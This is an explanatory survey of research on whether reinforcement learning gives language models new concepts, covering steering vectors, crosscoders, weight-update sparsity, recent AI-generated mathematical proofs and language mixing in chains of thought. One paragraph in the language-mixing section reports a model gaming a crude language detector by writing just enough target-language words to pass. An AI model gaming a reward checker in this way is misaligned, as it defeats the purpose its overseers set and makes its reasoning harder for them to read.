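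Many of the reasoning models that researchers compare in this way never went through reinforcement learning. Their developers used *distillation*, training a smaller model to imitate solutions written by a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek-R1. Anything new in the distilled model could come from the larger model's reinforcement learning or from its pretraining, so distilled models are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

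### Steering a model towards backtracking

Each layer of a language model reads a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and adds to it. Researchers can add a list of their own, a *steering vector*, and watch how the output changes. A common way to make one is to subtract two averages:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h \text{ near the behaviour}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \text{ overall})$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer. If $h$ had only two numbers, and its average was (3, 1) near the behaviour and (1, 1) overall, the steering vector would be the difference, (2, 0).

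Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used this method to study backtracking, in which a model drops one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made from it by distillation. Another language model marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 of its solutions. The researchers then ran both models on these solutions and computed a vector from each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began.

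When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. This vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. They conclude that fine-tuning attached a new behaviour to a representation the base model already had.

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. Some similarity is expected, since one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other and both processed the same text. But about 45% of each vector's squared length (1 − 0.74²) is perpendicular to the other vector.

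It is also unclear what the direction represents. It does not directly raise the probability of "wait", so it may represent something more abstract, such as doubt. But it is active in most contexts, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues present their result as an existence proof from a single model. It shows that imitation can reuse an old representation, but not whether reinforcement learning does the same.

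### Steering a base model with its reasoning version

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares four models trained by reinforcement learning from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project with four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It also includes QwQ-32B, which had supervised training on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning.

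They first used a *sparse autoencoder* to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. For each category, they then trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards predicting the reasoning model's next token.

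Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model follows along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the autoencoder identifies the category of the reasoning model's current activation, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, its ORZ version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%. The hybrid thus closed 60% of the gap. The table gives this percentage for seven of the nine pairs:

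| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-8B | distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
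| R1-Distill-32B | distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | both | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The average is about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning and 8.5% for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms that its base model already has, while distillation adds new ones.

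Control experiments support part of this by showing that the gains depend on the trained vectors. In two of the ORZ pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing categories at random closed only 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

But the hybrid also receives help that the base model could not supply. The reasoning model runs throughout, and where its predictions differ from the base model's, the base model may be about to make a mistake. The ORZ hybrids steer about 25 to 60 tokens in a 500-token solution, and some of the reasoning model's knowledge about the problem could enter through the choice of which tokens to steer.

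Even if the conclusion is right, knowing when to use a method is a kind of knowledge, and it may be much of what AlphaZero adds to human chess.

For the two larger ORZ models, about half of the gap on the MATH problems remains unexplained. These models may have new mechanisms, or steering with a handful of vectors may be too crude to recover the full gap. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about the distilled models. For R1-Distill-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues studied, steering the base model, Llama, recovered almost none of the gap. This result is consistent with Ward and colleagues' finding if Llama already represented the cue for backtracking but had no mechanism that responded to it until distillation created one.

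*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) studies models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and concludes that training reorganises the whole course of a model's reasoning. It models a chain of thought as a sequence of switches between a few internal states, each with its own pattern of activity. The transitions between states were more distinct in reasoning models than in their base models, and transplanting the reasoning models' dynamics into base models improved results on hard problems. "Reasoning fine-tuning" can mean either distillation or reinforcement learning, so this result alone doesn't show which of them causes the change. The reorganisation could also happen without the model learning any new concepts.

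### Dictionaries trained on two models

A more direct way to look for new concepts is to train one sparse dictionary on both networks, an instrument that researchers call a *crosscoder*. It takes the two models' activations on the same text, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and computes one set of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations from these shared strengths:

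$$a_1 \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_{1,i}, \qquad a_2 \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_{2,i}$$

Each feature $i$ has one direction vector in the base model, $d_{1,i}$, and one in the trained model, $d_{2,i}$. If both are long, the models share the feature. If $d_{1,i}$ is close to zero and $d_{2,i}$ is long, the feature helps describe only the trained model, so training may have added it.

This standard design tends to favour shared features, because an entry that serves both models reduces the error for both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model alone. The method can still miss many differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several versions on ten models fine-tuned to have some narrow peculiarity. Earlier versions found a feature that could account for the peculiarity in only four to six of the ten models, while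 the paper's own version found one in all ten.

The change to be found in those ten models was already known, but nobody knows in advance what feature reinforcement learning might add. Finding no new features would therefore be weak evidence that training added none. Venhoff and colleagues also point out that a rule for coordinating several mechanisms may not correspond to any single direction, in which case a crosscoder would not detect it.

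### How many weights change

Another approach compares models' parameters instead of their activations. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the parameters of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged (86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

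In two further experiments, the researchers repeated a training run but updated only the parameters that had changed the first time. On average, the resulting models did at least as well as those from the first runs, and their parameters were almost identical.

A model could learn a lot even if only a small share of its weights change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed amount to about 94 billion, more than most language models have in total. The changes were also spread over nearly all the layers. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the changes, it exceeded 99% of the possible maximum, so the updates were not confined to a few directions.

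Part of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Models usually store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stay the same. A change disappears in rounding if it is smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. The weight would need some 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. (Training software keeps a more precise copy in which the small steps add up.)

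Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticise Mukherjee and colleagues for treating any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, because a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. Using a threshold that depends on the size of the weight, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of parameters unchanged. The lowest figures came from the long ProRL runs, which altered more than 60% of the stored weights. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee's group likewise attributes this stability to very small updates that rounding suppresses.

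Rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs with different data and algorithms. In one set of weights, 58% of the positions that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The starting model therefore influences which weights change, but the overlap does not show what those changes do.

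Mukherjee and colleagues found that rejection fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on its own successful outputs, also left 91.2% of parameters unchanged. They therefore attribute the small changes mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that learning from its own samples keeps a model near its starting point.

### What thirteen parameters can hold

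A much stricter limit on what training can store comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a language model and trained only a short list of numbers, $v_1, \dots, v_u$, which determines the change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,M\,V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the few directions in which $W$ acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and many layers share the same numbers $v_i$. Such an update can only recombine directions that the layer already uses.

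Morris and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The model learned directly by reinforcement learning, without distillation, but its developers had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The size of the gain is uncertain because, in a comparison on several benchmarks, Morris and colleagues use a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the original model, taken from an earlier project. Against that baseline, training the 13 numbers adds less than four points. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore reflect the format of the answers or other details of the test.

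Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, the same as the 26-character sentence "Check each step carefully." in plain text. An update this small can't hold a collection of new facts or worked proofs. To help with many different problems, it has to change something that the model's solutions to them have in common. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

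The rewards contain little information. The model attempted each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems four times in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Each attempt was marked right or wrong, so the checker supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Supervised fine-tuning also has to fit the wording of the example solutions, most of which is irrelevant to getting the answer right. Morris and colleagues think this is why supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates.

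These limits apply to information that comes from outside the model, not to what the model can work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet for centuries human players missed good plans that follow from them. Similarly, a 26-byte change that makes a model check its steps could lead it to output a proof that nobody has written down and that was never in its weights.

Thirteen numbers are also not enough for everything that reinforcement learning does. The table gives accuracy (%) after GRPO on harder problems, with the scores for no training and full training taken from the earlier project:

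| Numbers trained | 7B-Instruct, six tests | 7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | Math-7B, six tests | Math-7B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.3 | 3.3 | 37.2 | 13.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 16.0 | not reported | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 16.7 | 43.7 | 20.0 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 | 30.0 |
| all (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 20.0 | 59.5 | 40.0 |

Training 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the average gain from full training, but gave the mathematics model only 29%. On AIME 2024, the mathematics model scored 10 points lower (three problems out of 30) than with full training, even with 100,000 trained parameters. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

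Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to change a model differently from these small updates. Zhu and colleagues found that it mostly avoids a layer's strongest directions, which are the only ones that Morris and colleagues' method can adjust. Their experiment therefore shows how little change is enough to raise scores on these tests, but it does not measure how much a model stores when training can change every weight.

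### Concepts without a human name

Ward and colleagues chose a behaviour that people already had a word for. Venhoff and colleagues used an autoencoder to find categories, but a language model then named and described each one from example sentences. They decided how many categories to keep based partly on how well a language model could sort sentences using those names and descriptions, which favours categories that are easy to describe. The autoencoder's dictionary also had at most 15 entries, which would leave little room for an unusual concept that the model being studied rarely uses.

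Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is a general problem. They assume that people and machines divide the world up differently, so some machine concepts have no human equivalent. Researchers who expect human concepts will tend to find them. One of the paper's examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network that researchers gave this name because its activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet described.

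Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may always be able to describe a new concept with existing words, in a sentence or a paragraph, but they say the description would often be too long to use. People can form the words "houseboat" and "courthouse" only because they have a short word for a house. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, a concept without a name may still be within human understanding. The four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, without names.

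Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this may have been true while machines were catching up with people, but that superhuman systems will widen the gap. For language models, they assume the gap will widen, which is what comparisons of base and trained models are supposed to test.

Some researchers propose making new words that both people and models can use. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The researchers add a token for the new word and train only its embedding, until prompts containing the word produce the intended kind of response. In their demonstrations, one word controls the length of responses and another makes them more varied. A third stands for the model's own standard of a good response, so that people can use the word to learn what that standard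 is.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asks a model what its new words mean. The researchers gave one new word the embedding of "single", then trained it to make the model give incorrect answers. When they asked the model to describe this kind of answer, it specifically mentioned incorrect information. New words also controlled combinations of up to three properties better than examples in the prompt did.

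In that test, people could check the model's description because they had chosen the concept themselves. They could not do this for a concept that only the model has. Like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, the model might give a description that sounds plausible to a person. A safer test would be to check whether people who learn the word from examples can predict what the model does with it.

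### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied which internal representations a model can express in words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, they introduce the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they compute the average effect of a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ on the final layer, at the same token and at later ones:

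$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Averaging over 1,000 prompts makes the result reflect what an activation tends to make the model write across contexts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation makes the model most likely to write, now or later.

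When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the representations the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. They compare these representations to a shared workspace that many parts of the network can read from and write to.

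They also compared a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, words for the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. Post-training usually combines several methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning. The change is also in when familiar words become active, and the lens could hardly have shown any other kind of change because it scores only tokens already in the vocabulary. If training gave a word a meaning specific to the model, the lens would still display the same word.

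Most of the model's features lie outside this workspace, and the basic lens cannot translate them into words. If complex reasoning depends on the workspace, a concept with no word may be hard to use in such reasoning. But a strong chess player's immediate sense that a position is good is closer to the automatic processing that continued when the researchers suppressed the workspace. If reinforcement learning gave a language model such intuitions, they could influence its choices without appearing in the lens.

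To look for concepts that reinforcement learning added, researchers could adapt the method that produced AlphaZero's concept vectors without labels. They could search for directions that separate a model's successful attempts from its failures, discard those already present in the base model, and keep the ones that help another model learn. They would need to name a direction only after it had passed these tests.

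## New mathematical results from reasoning models

If a reasoning model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, its proof is absent from human text in the most literal sense.

Checking that nobody has already proved a result takes some care. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

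### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs. Away from the edges, each grid point has 16 others at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$, and shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes these distances one unit. A distance of $\sqrt{1105}$ gives 32 neighbours. With the best distance for each $n$, the number of pairs grows like $n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$. The term $c/\log\log n$ tends to zero, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as $n$ grows.

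On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened proof, followed by separate comments from each of the nine authors. The proof starts from the correspondence between grid points and the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems called number fields. In the fields it used, each number corresponds to a list of $f$ complex numbers, its coordinates. The construction collects suitably rescaled integers of the field whose coordinates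 all lie within some radius, then keeps one coordinate of each as a point in the plane.

If a number has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, adding it to a point gives another point exactly one unit away. The construction therefore needs many such numbers. Suppose that a field with $f$ coordinates gives at most $100^f$ points and at least $110^f$ unit distances. Since $\log 110 / \log 100$ is about 1.02, the number of pairs is at least $n^{1.02}$, however large $f$ is. (The 100 and 110 are invented. In the shortened proof the exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.)

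These two bases stay fixed only if the integers of the fields do not become too sparse as $f$ grows. Suitable fields come from infinite class field towers, which Golod and Shafarevich constructed in 1964.

OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine authors, to check the proof because he knew this part of number theory, and he soon accepted it. Programs have also checked the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. It has 14,831 lines and assumes only two earlier published results. A second, independent Lean version assumes the same two.

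### How familiar the methods were

Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Coding theorists had used class field towers to build lattices, and the argument that produces many numbers of absolute value 1 resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. Alon and colleagues say the new idea was to let the degree of the field grow without limit. Erdős's construction uses more and more primes in a fixed field, whereas the model fixed the primes and used larger and larger fields. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, notes that number theorists know this change of perspective from other problems. He considers the proof very human, though extremely ingenious.

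Sawin explains why people had not found it. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one other number field and take more and more of its integers. The calculation then gives exactly Erdős's bound, whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree but found the prospect daunting. Without the model's proof, the same group of experts had no particular reason to look for a counterexample, but Melanie Matchett Wood believes they would have found one if they had spent as long looking as they spent reading the model's.

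Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Its difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

where $k$ is the length in bits of a hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and $t$ is the time the expert would then need. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, or somewhat more for an expert who firmly believes the conjecture. Another hint would be to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than for Guth and Katz's proof about the related problem of distinct distances.

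A 20-bit hint picks out one of about a million possibilities. A system with wide knowledge and a lot of time could reach a proof of that kind by trying many approaches, without any single deep idea. Gowers says he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample instead of proving the conjecture, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal, and he expects that models will soon solve problems that are harder to explain this way.

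### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from a model it had not made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model.

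About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean shows that a formal proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The written paper may also contain a different argument from the Lean proof. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution.

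The results without a Lean version are less certain. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error and revised another 14. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, and more may need changes, because most had received little outside scrutiny by then. News reports disagree about whether OpenAI or outside experts found the error. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects that most of the results are correct or repairable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

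One of the most closely examined results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October human experts had understood the proof, which they had not managed with other recent AI proofs. This result did not come from the standard procedure, and people edited the text to make it readable.

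Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions are so specialised. Who posed a problem matters because it is easy to produce a truth that nobody has written down, for example by multiplying two random 50-digit numbers. A new theorem is stronger evidence of knowledge beyond human writing if people had tried and failed to prove it, as they had with the unit distance conjecture.

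### A fixed list of open problems

Even an impressive set of solved problems is weak evidence of a model's general ability if its developer chose which results to publish. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that avoids this selective reporting. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty, and the research institute Epoch AI gave every model the same 68. To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, in one attempt, within 72 hours and a $300 budget.

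Of the five systems in the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. That rate is low, but an expert chose the problems partly for their difficulty. Epoch AI has since listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, including any that people found without AI. As of 29 October, no model it had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all of those solutions came after that. The models therefore could not have learned them in training. There could still be an older solution that everyone had overlooked, as with GPT-5.

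### Proofs that few people understand

Experts could read the unit distance proof quickly, but later proofs are much longer. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five physicists appointed by the company confirmed that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, matches the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

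On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, checked it with several independent programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified both the statement and the proof.

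Reading 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 24 years of full-time work, but a person could in principle follow any one of them. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, so every new term can be traced back through its definition to concepts people already use. Such a proof is new knowledge in human vocabulary, even if nobody yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler.

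His announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also describes who contributed what. The argument builds on one that Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge chose the setting and planned to combine two ideas, one of them new. Claude then proposed steps that amazed him. One was to apply theta lifts, an operation familiar to specialists in number theory, in a chain whose length is the square root of the number of terms in the sum under study. For a sum of a million terms, that means 1,000 lifts. Using so many was the surprising part.

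### The part played by reinforcement learning

None of this shows that reinforcement learning produced the new ideas. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics, and its announcement does not mention reinforcement learning. Based on the company's earlier statements, reinforcement learning was probably involved. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model drew on recent advances in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not reported whether the base model would have found any of the proofs with the same amount of computation.

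The role of reinforcement learning is much clearer for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from its own verified proofs in Lean. But its best-known results are solutions to 2024 olympiad problems that people had already solved.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, has found new results by a different method. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, a second program scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompt for the next round. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, based on a 1969 algorithm, needed 49. The language model's parameters don't change during the search, so a model can contribute to a new result without learning from the outcome if something else tests its proposals and keeps the good ones.

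The chain of thought for the unit distance proof hints at what reinforcement learning might add. Shankar notes that in a large majority of its thoughts, the model tried to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. A model that imitated those experts would presumably have mostly tried to prove it. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether they agree with experts, so training may have weakened the model's preference for expert opinion, as it did when AlphaGo played move 37. The wording of the prompt could have had the same effect.

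### Distinguishing new ideas from new combinations

A model trained on most published mathematics can combine methods even when no single person knows all of them. A thousand techniques form 499,500 pairs, and people have tried very few of those pairs on any one problem. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at combining techniques, as the experiments with nested functions showed, without teaching it any new ones. The model may also draw on ideas that people had but never published. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

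A developer could test how much a proof depends on published methods by training a model without the relevant papers. If a model that had never seen any work on class field towers still invented something equivalent, recombination would be a poor explanation. Running the base model on the same problem with the same budget would test how much later training contributed. Both experiments are expensive, and outsiders cannot do either with an unreleased model.

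Outsiders can study the proofs themselves. Following Gowers's measure, they could give experts the problem and the relevant literature, then count how many hints the experts need. If a proof is written in Lean, they can also list every definition it introduces. Most will be bookkeeping, but a definition that has no counterpart in the literature and shortens the proofs of several unrelated theorems would be good evidence of a new mathematical concept, which mathematicians could then learn and name.

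## Mixing of languages in chains of thought

Outcome-based reinforcement learning lets a model write its chain of thought in any words and any language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without human examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* later published, the model's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese.

People who speak two languages also switch between them, often in mid-sentence, which linguists call *code-switching*. Whether language mixing in models is different depends on when they switch and whether switching improves their reasoning. If training can change the language in which a model reasons, it might also produce words with no human equivalent.

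### A reward for staying in one language

The DeepSeek researchers wanted a model that people could read, so they trained a second one, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model. They first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. In the reinforcement learning that followed, they added a *language-consistency reward* to the reward for the answer:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

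A chain of thought with 5 Chinese words among 95 English ones gets a language reward of 0.95 instead of 1. This difference is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, so a correct attempt in mixed languages still scores higher than a wrong one entirely in English. But GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences. Suppose that all 16 attempts at an easy problem are correct, and half of them contain 5% foreign words. Only the language reward then differs, so the English-only attempts get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1, just as if the mixed ones had been wrong. The language reward therefore has the most influence on problems that the model can already solve.

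To measure this reward's effect on performance, the researchers trained a distilled model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. The model's language consistency fell during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left performance on mathematics about the same but slightly lowered performance on programming.

Later papers cite this loss as a sign that mixing helps reasoning. The evidence is weak, since the loss was slight and occurred on one of two benchmarks in one small model. Any extra reward also makes training optimise for something besides correct answers, which could slightly lower accuracy even if mixing were useless. Comparing the full-sized models doesn't show whether mixing helps either. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) and lower on a Chinese olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%), but their training differed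 in much more than the language reward.

A cruder language reward, though meant to make the chain of thought readable, can make it less so. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models trained with a detector that made a single yes-or-no decision about the language of a whole response, while a stronger model judged the reasoning. One model used enough words of the target language to pass the detector and wrote the rest in English and Chinese. The paper's example, a jumble of Thai, Chinese and formulas, is nearly unreadable.

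### Mixing at successive stages of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find out which stage of training causes mixing. They gave a series of models the 500 problems of MATH500 in Chinese and in English. A program then counted the switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas and the names of mathematical functions. The table gives the results for the Chinese prompts:

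| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
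| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

In the Qwen family, the base model mixed languages in about one in seven of its Chinese answers. Fine-tuning and human feedback made this rarer, probably because the people who write and rate example answers prefer a single language. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, however, mixed languages in more than three quarters of its answers. Answer length explains little of this difference, because QwQ-32B-Preview also switched more often per token, on average once every 217 tokens compared with once every 1,987 for the instruction-tuned model.

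Reasoning models usually go through other stages of training besides reinforcement learning, so comparing published models does not isolate its effect. Li and colleagues therefore call their claim about RLVR preliminary. They suspect that the newer QwQ-32B mixes languages less than the preview version because its developers added some language constraint.

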